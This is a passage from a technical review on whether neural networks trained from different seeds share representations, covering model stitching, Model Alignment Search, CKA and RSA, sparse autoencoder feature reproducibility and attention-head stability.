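Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one image classifier on greyscale handwritten digits and another on plain patches of colour. They then trained a stitch from the colour classifier into the digit classifier, matching each of ten colours to one of the ten digits. The stitched model was right 100% of the time at every layer they tried, compared with 99.0% for the digit classifier alone, even though the colour patches contain no shapes. Stitching into a digit classifier also succeeded when they replaced the colour classifier with ten random vectors, one per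 class, plus noise.

The connected layers also don't always need to be at similar depths. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and Lu, 2022) found that a late layer of one network can often feed a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) trains the stitched model to reproduce B's internal activations from the stitch up to the second-to-last layer. The paper presents this as a compromise between matching outputs, which is too lenient because the stitch can exploit quirks of the receiving model, and matching activations, which is too strict because it penalises errors that would not affect later layers.

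### Model Alignment Search

Grant's own method, Model Alignment Search (MAS), combines stitching with DAS. Instead of a map from A to B, it learns one matrix for each model, which takes that model's activations into a common space:

$$Q_i = a_i U_i,$$

where $U_i$ is orthogonal and $a_i$ is a scale. The first $k$ coordinates of the common space form a shared block, which should hold the information that drives behaviour. The other coordinates stay private to each model. An intervention takes the block from a source activation in model $j$ and puts it into a target activation in model $i$:

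$$h_i' = Q_i^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_i\,h_i^{\text{target}} + D\,Q_j\,h_j^{\text{source}}\big).$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the $k$ shared coordinates and zeros elsewhere. When $i = j$, this is the ordinary DAS swap. The full procedure is:

1. Choose $k$ and collect pairs of inputs, one for the source and one for the target.
2. Swap the block in all four ways: A to A, B to B, A to B and B to A.
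3. After each swap, let the target model continue, and compare its output with what the source's information calls for.
4. Adjust $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ by gradient descent on the average of the four losses.
5. Measure the accuracy of all four swaps on new pairs and report the lowest.

Suppose two networks count objects. A stores the count in its first coordinate and something irrelevant in its second. B stores something irrelevant in its first coordinate and the negative of the count in its second. Then $Q_A$ can be the identity and $Q_B$ the 90° rotation that sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. For an input with 2 objects, A's activation might be (2, 3). For an input with 5, B's activation might be (1, −5), which becomes (5, 1) in the common space.

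With $k = 1$, copying the block from B to A gives (5, 3), so A continues as if its input had contained 5 objects and keeps its own irrelevant value. Copying from A to B turns (5, 1) into (2, 1). Undoing the rotation gives (1, −2), so B now has a count of 2.

If A had a third coordinate holding a copy of the count that the rest of the model doesn't use, its activation would be (2, 3, 2). A one-way stitch from A to B could rely on this copy alone. In MAS, a block containing only this copy fails whenever A is the target, because writing a new count there doesn't change A's output. This is why the swaps within each model matter, and why Grant reports the worst direction of transfer.

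A direction halfway between the real count and the inert copy still passes all four tests, because the two coordinates always change together. Grant acknowledges that MAS isn't guaranteed to remove all irrelevant activity.

MAS can also map individual directions from one model to the other. Let $V_i$ be the first $k$ rows of $U_i$. A direction $v$ in A's shared subspace corresponds to $V_B^\top V_A v$ in B. Applying the same rotation to the rows of $V_A$ and $V_B$ changes none of the swaps, so the method identifies a shared subspace and a matching between its directions, but no particular axes.

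If $k$ equals the full width, the swap replaces everything, and MAS becomes stitching with a scaled rotation. MAS still needs fewer matrices when there are many runs, since comparing ten seeds takes ten matrices with MAS and 90 with one-way stitching. Mapping run A to run C through run B also gives the same result as mapping A to C directly, which separately fitted maps don't guarantee. But Grant tested only pairs, and notes that adding more models might make the fit worse.

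### Counting networks that differ only in seed

Grant's main experiments used gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and carry a single state vector, here with 128 entries. The input was a series of 1 to 20 object tokens of three kinds, followed by a trigger. The network then had to produce one response token for each object token and stop. Before the comparison, every network was more than 99.99% accurate. After a swap, Grant counted a trial as correct only if every predictable token was right, so a count off by one was a failure.

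The behaviour transferred almost fully between GRUs with different seeds, both at the input embeddings and in the recurrent state. Swapping a block of as few as 4 of the 128 dimensions was enough. At the same block sizes, MAS scored about as well between two networks as DAS did within one, so swapping between seeds added little error.

One-way stitching scored nearly perfectly with a matrix of rank 2, but the mechanism may still have more than two dimensions. A 4-dimensional swap leaves the target's other 124 dimensions in place, and any trace of the old count there can interfere with the new one. A stitch discards the target's old values in those dimensions too, so it only has to place each count somewhere on a plane from which the receiving network continues correctly.

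MAS can also fail between well-trained networks, which makes its success between seeds more informative. Grant trained other GRUs to give the count modulo 4, or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a single number variable that controlled the output in each of these GRUs, but MAS showed that they represented number differently from the GRUs trained to give the plain count. MAS therefore doesn't align every pair of networks that have such a variable.

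The evidence about seeds is limited. Grant trained two seeds per task and added two more for comparisons within a task. Four seeds give at most six pairs, and each seed appears in three of them, so standard errors computed over pairs probably understate how much a new seed could differ. Counting to 20 is also much simpler than the language modeling the PolyPythias were trained on, and most of Grant's networks were recurrent.

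The largest models in the study were copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Grant fine-tuned on toxic or non-toxic text, using three seeds for each. Toxic models aligned better with one another than with non-toxic ones. But all the copies started from the same pretrained weights and probably still shared most of their coordinates, so this result is weak evidence about how well models pretrained from different seeds would align.

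### Where CKA and RSA disagree with the causal score

The common alternatives to a causal score compare how two models arrange the same kinds of input. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of activations in each model, then correlates the two lists of distances. Grant used cosine distances among 1,000 activations and Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from matrices $C_A$ and $C_B$ of pairwise similarities:

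$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_A H C_B H)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(C_A H C_A H)\;\operatorname{tr}(C_B H C_B H)}}, \qquad H = I - \tfrac1N \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $N$ is the number of activations and $H$ subtracts the means. Neither measure uses the models' outputs. If most of the variation in the activations is along inert directions, those directions largely determine the score.

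Rotating a model's activations leaves cosine distances unchanged, so RSA doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. CKA usually doesn't either, but Grant first divided each coordinate by its own standard deviation. That step depends on the axes, so two runs that differ only by a rotation could score below 1.

For the input embeddings of GRUs with different seeds, RSA was low although behaviour transferred almost fully. This seems largely due to the use of Spearman's rank correlation, because Grant got values close to the maximum with Pearson's. The difference probably arises because the sample contained only six kinds of token. If their embeddings are nearly orthogonal, the distance is 0 between copies of the same token and about 1 between different tokens. Pearson's correlation mostly reflects this gap, while Spearman's also depends on the order of the 15 nearly equal distances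 between different tokens, which can vary arbitrarily with the seed. The low RSA is therefore weak evidence against correlational measures in general.

The disagreement over GRUs and two-layer transformers is more serious. CKA and RSA suggested more similarity between their hidden states than the low MAS score did. Earlier work had shown that these transformers recompute the count from the previous tokens at each step, so changing the hidden state at one position doesn't give the transformer a new running count, even if its activations are arranged like the GRU's. These two models differ in architecture, but two seeds of a language model could show a milder form of the same problem if one moves information to a later token sooner than the other.

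*Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026) cites consistent evidence from a preregistered study by Cardenas Piepereit, in which activations transferred causally in only one of three pairs of language models, although representations were about as similar in all three pairs.

### Whether a flexible enough map can align anything

The main objection to methods like MAS is that the search may create the correspondence it reports. Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a network solves a task, gives every input a distinct activation at each layer, and can produce every output from each layer, then under a few further conditions some invertible map aligns it with *any* algorithm for the task. The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and the map may be extremely overfitted. But learned nonlinear maps also found the name-order variable in trained Pythia models with 31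 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task being tested.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that linear swaps can also mislead. Suppose a layer's activation is $(f, 0)$, where $f$ is +1 or −1 and reaches the output by another route. Later layers ignore the first coordinate. The second could change the output, but it is zero for every input. Swapping either coordinate alone therefore leaves the output unchanged. However, copying the component along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ from an input with $f = 1$ into one with $f = -1$ changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now nonzero, so the output changes, although the layer normally plays no part in the behaviour.

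If two runs both had such a direction, all four MAS swaps would work. The risk is greatest inside MLPs. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 hidden units write to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that subspaces of the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the proposed test for such illusions also rejects sound directions. The test deletes the part of a direction that the next weight matrix ignores and checks whether the swap still works. In their example, three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the network outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. Swapping the third unit to change $x$ from 1 to 5 gives the correct output, 5. After the deletion, the same swap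 gives 1.8. They add that the suspect MLP directions in GPT-2 produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of swaps, on a task where the model's accuracy is 91.6%. They interpret this as a failure to find anything.

Comparing swapped activations with natural ones avoids part of this dispute. It would reveal the problem in the first example, because the model never produces (0, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that mean-difference, SAE and DAS interventions all push activations away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if it lies along directions that later layers ignore. To limit harmful shifts, the paper adds a penalty that pulls each swapped activation towards a natural one with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the shift without lowering accuracy.

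### Controls for a comparison between seeds

Restricting the map to rotations removes much of its freedom, and matching only a small block removes more. At a width of 128, a full rotation between two models has 8,128 free parameters, while choosing a 4-dimensional block in each model and matching the two takes 998. Grant trained on 10,000 interventions. In the name task, rotations did not match the perfect scores that nonlinear maps reached on untrained models.

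Rotations can still give misleading results. Sutter and colleagues found that, with rotations, the model's accuracy was sometimes higher after the swap than before it. Rotations also might not have prevented Smith and colleagues' result with random vectors. Ten random vectors in a wide layer are nearly orthogonal and similar in length, so a rotation can send them close to any other ten such vectors. Rotations are a stricter test for a variable such as a count, where the distances between many values have to match.

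The test data should contain new values as well as new examples. Sutter and colleagues found that a nonlinear map failed to generalise when they trained and tested it on different sets of names. Grant tested on new interventions, but the counts came from the same range as in training. A stricter test would fit the matrices on some counts and evaluate them on others, or fit them on some nouns and verbs and evaluate agreement on new ones.

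Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used several of these precautions within single models. They trained DAS subspaces that determine whether a model reports, for example, an object's real colour or its colour in a painting. They counted only the margin by which these subspaces outperformed random subspaces and a cruder swap. In steering tests, they compared the real direction with 20 random ones, each direction at its own best strength, because single random draws had proved unreliable. A subspace trained on one kind of context, such as beliefs, also controlled others, such as the past, which would be surprising if it had only overfitted its training data.

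For two seeds, the equivalent control is to choose a random $k$-dimensional block in each model, train only the matching between the blocks, and compare the score with that of the full search.

The search also needs a run on untrained networks. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the stitch itself learns. Grant doesn't report this control for MAS. The worst-direction score would be misleading here, because an untrained network can't count, so swaps into it should fail and keep the lowest score low however much the search itself learns. Swaps *from* it are more informative, because its state contains traces of the tokens it has read, which a trained network might be able to use. This control therefore needs a separate score for each of the four directions.

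## Whether dictionary features recur across seeds

Researchers now take many of the directions they test from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than from labelled prompts or DAS. An SAE's training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same language model can contain different directions. If a direction appears in the SAE for one language model training run but not in the SAE for another, the difference may come from the SAEs rather than the language models. Below, "dictionary seed" means the SAE's seed, and "training seed" still means the language model's.

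### How an SAE produces directions

For an activation $h$ with $d$ entries, an SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than $h$, but only a few are nonzero for any one token. Each entry is a feature. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it fires, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, scaled to length 1, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Researchers usually add or remove this decoder direction when they intervene on a feature.

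Training reduces the squared error between $h$ and $\hat h$ while keeping $z$ sparse. A ReLU SAE encourages sparsity by penalizing the sum of the entries of $z$, and a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries.

Features come in an arbitrary order, so two dictionaries' features have to be matched before they can be compared. One can pair each feature with its nearest neighbor by cosine similarity in the other dictionary, or find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine similarity. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) also mentions work based on optimal transport, which can divide one feature among several partners.

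Suppose feature $a_1$ has cosines of 0.9 and 0.6 with $b_1$ and $b_2$, and $a_2$ has cosines of 0.8 and 0.3 with them. Nearest-cosine matching pairs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$. The one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine, 1.4, pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, nearest-cosine matching gives two matches and one-to-one assignment gives one.

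### Retraining the dictionary on the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model fixed and changed only the SAE's initial weights. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched features between the two SAEs once by encoder rows and once by decoder columns. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

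On Pythia, only 42% of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were shared between seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbor by cosine similarity, instead of assigning features one-to-one, made almost no difference on Pythia.

The cosine threshold matters because matching assigns each feature its best available partner, even when none is close. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the encoder and decoder matchings can agree on a pair whose directions are far apart.

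Training more SAEs uncovered more partners, but slowly. With nine dictionary seeds, about 35% of features still appeared in only one SAE. Some of these had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

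The overlap fell with larger SAE dictionaries and larger $k$, and rose with longer training. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistency score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. This score averages the similarity of matched pairs, so it can be high even if a sizeable minority of features have no good match.

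Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether SAEs have trained long enough for their features to recur across seeds. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their average best-match cosine similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended near 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level.

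### Which features recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured recurrence for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, using the same billion tokens in the same order. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's direction.

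The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They report that 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable in one comparison, and 45% and 8% in another with the same settings.

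The average of 75% is also the share of features that a typical pair of these SAEs has in common, so it can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. It is probably higher because the dictionaries are smaller, the models and layers are different, and the matching rule is looser, using only decoder directions.

The type of SAE changes the result a great deal. These are some of the results for GPT-2 layer 7:

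| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned firing threshold per feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE is the most reproducible but reconstructs activations least well. Longer training improves reproducibility only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens.

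Unstable features mostly respond to how words are spelled, for example to words starting with "Tor". Stable ones more often respond to phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of stable and unstable features by switching off groups of them, inserting the resulting reconstruction into GPT-2, and measuring the change in next-token loss. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the team switched off four times as many unstable features, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency ($4 \times 0.18 = 0.72$). Switching off the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and the predictions far more.

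The features with the most effect are the ones that recur, which helps work on causal directions. But a rare feature can be important even if it has little effect on average loss. A feature for "Tor", for example, might determine the next token in the few places where it fires.

A control on an untrained GPT-2 supports using recurrence as a test. The share of stable features fell sharply in the untrained model, but many features still received high-scoring automatic explanations. A high-scoring explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

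### Why subspaces can recur when single features do not

Two dictionaries can describe the same part of activation space with different directions. In four dimensions, one SAE might use the four coordinate axes, and another might use

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets span the same space, so removing that whole space from an activation gives the same result with either dictionary. Removing a single axis would be quite different from removing its "nearest" partner in the other set.

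A better comparison in this case is the overlap between subspaces. If the columns of $B_1$ and $B_2$ are orthonormal bases of two $k$-dimensional subspaces, it is

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert B_1^\top B_2\rVert_F^2 ,$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/d$ for random ones. In the example, 16 squared cosines of 0.25 add up to 4, so the overlap is 1. For two language models with different training seeds, one would first rotate one of the bases with the fitted matrix $R$.

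Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They measured the effective rank of each group of decoder directions, which is roughly the number of dimensions the group spreads over. For groups of equal size, it was 59–65% of the model's width for unstable features and about 80% for stable ones. They also found that the leading directions of one SAE's unstable features captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable features as the second SAE's own leading directions did.

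These subspaces are large, however. An effective rank of 59% corresponds to about 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 59% of an arbitrary vector's squared length. The agreement is therefore informative mainly when the comparison uses only a few leading directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show that the mechanism can work. They built 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane, and summed eight at a time to make activations. SAEs trained on these sums almost always recovered the 80 general features. Features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the dictionaries recovered the plane itself much better than chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same origin.

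Comparing single directions between training seeds makes sense for stable features. Subspaces are a better unit for unstable features, because a single missing match is only weak evidence that two runs differ. Suppose a feature reappears in half of the SAEs retrained on run A. If run B represents the concept in the same way, one SAE trained on B will still lack the feature half the time, but five independent SAEs will all lack it only about 3% of the time.

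Researchers can also reduce this instability by combining dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that recurred most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features.

### An SAE from another training seed

McCann changed the language model's seed as well, applying SAEs trained on seed 1 of Pythia-70m to the other seeds' activations at the same seven points in the stack. The score was explained variance,

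$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean.

Averaged over seeds, the score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, and it was negative at the inner points from the third layer's output onward. After McCann rotated the other seeds' activations with a Procrustes fit, the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The same problem appears between the early and final checkpoints of seed 1, where an SAE scored 0.91 on its own checkpoint and −0.86 on the other, which rose to 0.73 after a rotation.

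A different mean alone can make explained variance negative. If a reconstruction is perfect except for a constant offset whose squared length is three times the variance, explained variance is $1 - 3 = -2$. McCann subtracted the means before fitting the rotation, so correcting the mean may account for part of the improvement. Scoring the SAE on activations with a corrected mean but no rotation would separate the two effects.

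The recovery is also weaker evidence for shared features than it looks. In the bracket model, McCann gave the SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. It reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.94–0.98, compared with 0.976–0.990 for rotated activations from other seeds. An SAE can therefore score almost as well on noise with the right covariance as on another seed's activations, even if the noise contains none of the features.

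A stricter test is whether the features fire on the same tokens. McCann ran two Pythia seeds on the same text, encoded both sets of activations with seed 1's SAE, and correlated each feature's activity across tokens. The average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 without a rotation, depending on the layer, and between 0.25 and 0.44 with one. With the rotation, between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5.

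Explained variance can be high even when correlations are weak, because a few high-variance directions dominate the reconstruction error while most features fire rarely. The rotation also fits low-variance directions poorly, so some features may fail to correspond because the rotation is inaccurate, and others because the two runs learned different features.

Another approach is to train a separate SAE on each run and match features by when they fire, which requires no map between the runs' coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) had already matched MLP neurons this way in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change when neurons fire, so they can be matched without a dictionary. Across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, 1–5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs.

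### The puzzle of the matching decoders

McCann also trained an SAE on each of the nine Pythia seeds and compared the SAEs' decoder directions without rotating them. The average best-match cosine was 0.91–0.93, and at the middle layers at least 99% of features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5. Such close matches would be very unlikely if the seeds' coordinates were unrelated.

Suppose model B is an exact copy of model A with its residual stream rotated by $Q$. If an SAE works well on A, then an SAE with weights

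$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top, \qquad W_{\text{dec}}' = Q\,W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b_{\text{dec}}' = Q\,b_{\text{dec}}$$

works equally well on B, with the same features active on every token. The decoder directions rotate together with the encoder's. If $Q$ is random, they should therefore match A's no better than random directions do.

McCann's SAEs had 4,096 features, and the model had 512 dimensions. Cosines between random directions in 512 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.044, and the largest of 4,096 such cosines is on average about 3.6 standard deviations above zero. A feature's best match would therefore have an expected cosine of about 0.16 by chance, or 0.17 if the sign is ignored. Liu derives this kind of chance level from the distribution of the largest cosine and finds that it agrees with simulated dictionaries to within 0.03%.

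An SAE's decoder has to write its reconstruction in the same coordinates that its encoder reads, so if two runs have unrelated coordinates, decoders that fit their own runs can't also align with each other. This conflicts with McCann's explanation that the decoders align across seeds while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

Something that the SAEs have in common besides the language models' features must produce the match. The likeliest candidate is their initial weights. If McCann started all nine SAEs from the same random dictionary and training moved the decoder directions only a little, they would still resemble one another at the end, whatever the language models had learned. This is an inference, since McCann doesn't report how the SAEs were initialised, but several facts support it:

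- McCann trained each Pythia SAE on activations from only 65,536 tokens, compared with a billion for Gerasimov and colleagues.
- Good reconstruction doesn't require a settled dictionary, as Liu's results show.
- A cosine of 0.91–0.93 between different language models is higher than the 0.80 that Song and colleagues report for TopK SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same random seed. They think this probably explains why other researchers could match features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 so well.

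In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary of the work, McCann recommends reporting the decoder cosine with the explained variance before and after rotation. If the SAEs had the same initial weights, the cosine can't show whether the models learned the same features.

Rotating one dictionary by $R$ before matching would distinguish the two explanations. If the decoders reflect features that both runs learned, the cosines should be near 0.16 without the rotation and high with it. If they reflect common initial weights, the reverse should be true. Comparing the indices of matched features is an even simpler check, because SAEs with the same initial weights would mostly match each feature with the one at the same index.

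## How far circuits differ between seeds

A direction affects the output only through the components that write it into the residual stream and read it later. In a model that predicts the next token, an attention head at token $i$ forms a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, compares it with keys $k_j = W_K h_j$ from the tokens so far, and adds to the stream

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,W_V h_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

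where $d_k$ is the length of the query. Moving $h_j$ along a direction that $W_K$ reads changes where the head attends, while a direction that $W_V$ reads changes what it copies. If two seeds do this work in different heads or layers, matching directions can take effect at different points in the two models.

### Matching heads across seeds

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The layer adds up the outputs of all its heads, so swapping the weights of heads 3 and 7 leaves the model's function unchanged. Head 3 of a layer in one seed is no more related to head 3 of the same layer in another seed than to any other head in that layer. Layer numbers are not arbitrary, because layers run in sequence.

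Researchers therefore match heads by what they do:

1. Run both models on the same prompts and record each head's attention pattern, the table of weights $a_{ij}$.
2. Pair each head with the head in the other model whose pattern is most similar.
3. Compare the layers of the paired heads and their behaviour on new prompts.
4. Ablate each head (replace its output with zero or its average) and compare the effects.

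Attention patterns are well suited to comparing seeds because their rows and columns are tokens. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change them, so the comparison needs no fitted map. Weights are less reliable for comparing circuits. In McCann's bracket model, two of the eight heads had almost no effect on the output, although their weights were about as large as those of heads that affected it. Training barely constrains the weights of such heads, so they can differ between seeds with little effect on the output.

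### Attention heads in retrained models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 configurations of a GPT-style model to measure how reliably heads recur across seeds. The configurations differed in depth (2, 4, 8 or 12 layers), number of heads, optimiser and whether the model had MLPs. Each configuration had 50 seeds, except the two 12-layer ones, which are the size of GPT-2 small and had five each.

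They took one seed as the anchor and scored each of its heads by

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\;\max_j\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\cos\big(A_i(p),\,A^{(n)}_j(p)\big),$$

where $A_i(p)$ is the anchor head's attention pattern on prompt $p$, written as one long vector, and $A^{(n)}_j(p)$ is the pattern of head $j$ in the same layer of seed $n$. A score of 1 means that every other seed has a head with the same pattern.

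Heads in the middle layers were the least stable across seeds. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way up, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly but left the pattern much the same. The best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, though middle-layer heads more often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

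Replacing Adam with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at every step, made heads more stable. The gain was clear in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without them, and it cost almost nothing in predictive performance. Bali and colleagues suggest that growing weights cause some of the instability. In all 18 configurations with more than two layers, layers with larger query weights were less stable, although the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. (In a two-layer model, this correlation has only two points, so it has to be 1 or −1.)

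The score has no fixed chance level, which complicates the comparison between layers. Suppose one head always attends to the first token and another always attends to the previous token. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their patterns agree only in the first two rows, so the cosine is $2/n$. The cosine is therefore 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty, although the heads follow the same two unrelated rules in both cases. This effect of prompt length may explain part of the sharp fall in stability that Bali and colleagues observed with longer prompts.

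Within a single model, heads in the same layer resembled each other most in the early and late layers and least in the middle. When all the heads in a layer are alike, any of them makes a good match for a head from another seed, so the dip in similarity between seeds in the middle layers may partly reflect the greater variety of heads there. Subtracting the average similarity between different heads of the same layer would help separate this effect from differences between seeds.

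Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream more stable than the heads, but they measured it with CKA. The two scores have different chance levels, so the size of the difference means little.

Unstable heads can still be important. Within each layer, Bali and colleagues correlated a head's stability with the damage from ablating it. The correlations were small and noisy but became more negative in later layers, so the less stable heads there tended to matter somewhat more. In GPT-2, by contrast, the dictionary features that recurred had the most effect.

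### The same job in a different layer

The attention head that does a specific job can also be in different layers in different seeds. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help Pythia models distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a model's two representations of "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. They also recorded each head's attention from "lamb" to the word before it.

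In the main Pythia-14M model, setting the query and key weights of two layer 3 heads to zero, one at a time or together, reduced the model's explained variance by about 21 percentage points more than doing the same to two other heads in that layer.

In all nine other seeds, performance also changed sharply at similar checkpoints, and attention to the disambiguating word grew most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Rivière and Trott describe the runs as trained on the same sequence of tokens. However, the PolyPythias seeds change both the initial weights and the batch composition, so either could explain the difference in layer.

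The evidence from the nine seeds covers only attention, because the ablations used only the main model. The heads in those seeds may also be doing something simpler than telling senses apart. In the test sentences, the disambiguating word always comes immediately before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous token would also attend to the disambiguating word. One of the two heads in the main model seems to work partly this way, since it attended mainly to "of" when Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb".

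A bracket-matching task gives a cleaner example, because the models have only one head per layer, so there is no need to work out which heads correspond between seeds. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets. To choose a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The second layer usually does this, with about 98% of its attention on the correct bracket. On harder versions of the task, blocking the attention connection to that bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

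One seed reached comparable accuracy using specialised attention in the first layer instead. Sharma and colleagues did not determine how common this solution is. They found a smaller difference among four seeds trained on subject–verb agreement, all of which scored above 99%. In three, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked this attention in both layers.

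As with subject number in BERT, testing at only one depth could mislead here. Removing a direction for bracket type between the two layers, at the closing position, would probably disrupt the divergent seed, because the information should already have arrived there, but have little effect on the other seeds.

### Six seeds of a retrieval model

In a larger example, Xu (2026, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*) trained six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model, with eight layers of 16 heads each, on children's stories. Some of the texts contained a secret code word that the model had to repeat later.

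Xu looked for heads whose output depends on the code word. For each head, Xu collected the outputs for 2,000 examples at the position where the answer is due, and computed the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the resulting matrix. The participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

is roughly the number of dimensions that the outputs occupy. A head that attends to the same position every time has a ratio near 1, while one that fetches different code words has a much higher ratio. In seed 42, four heads in the first layer rose from about 2 to more than 20 as the model learned the task.

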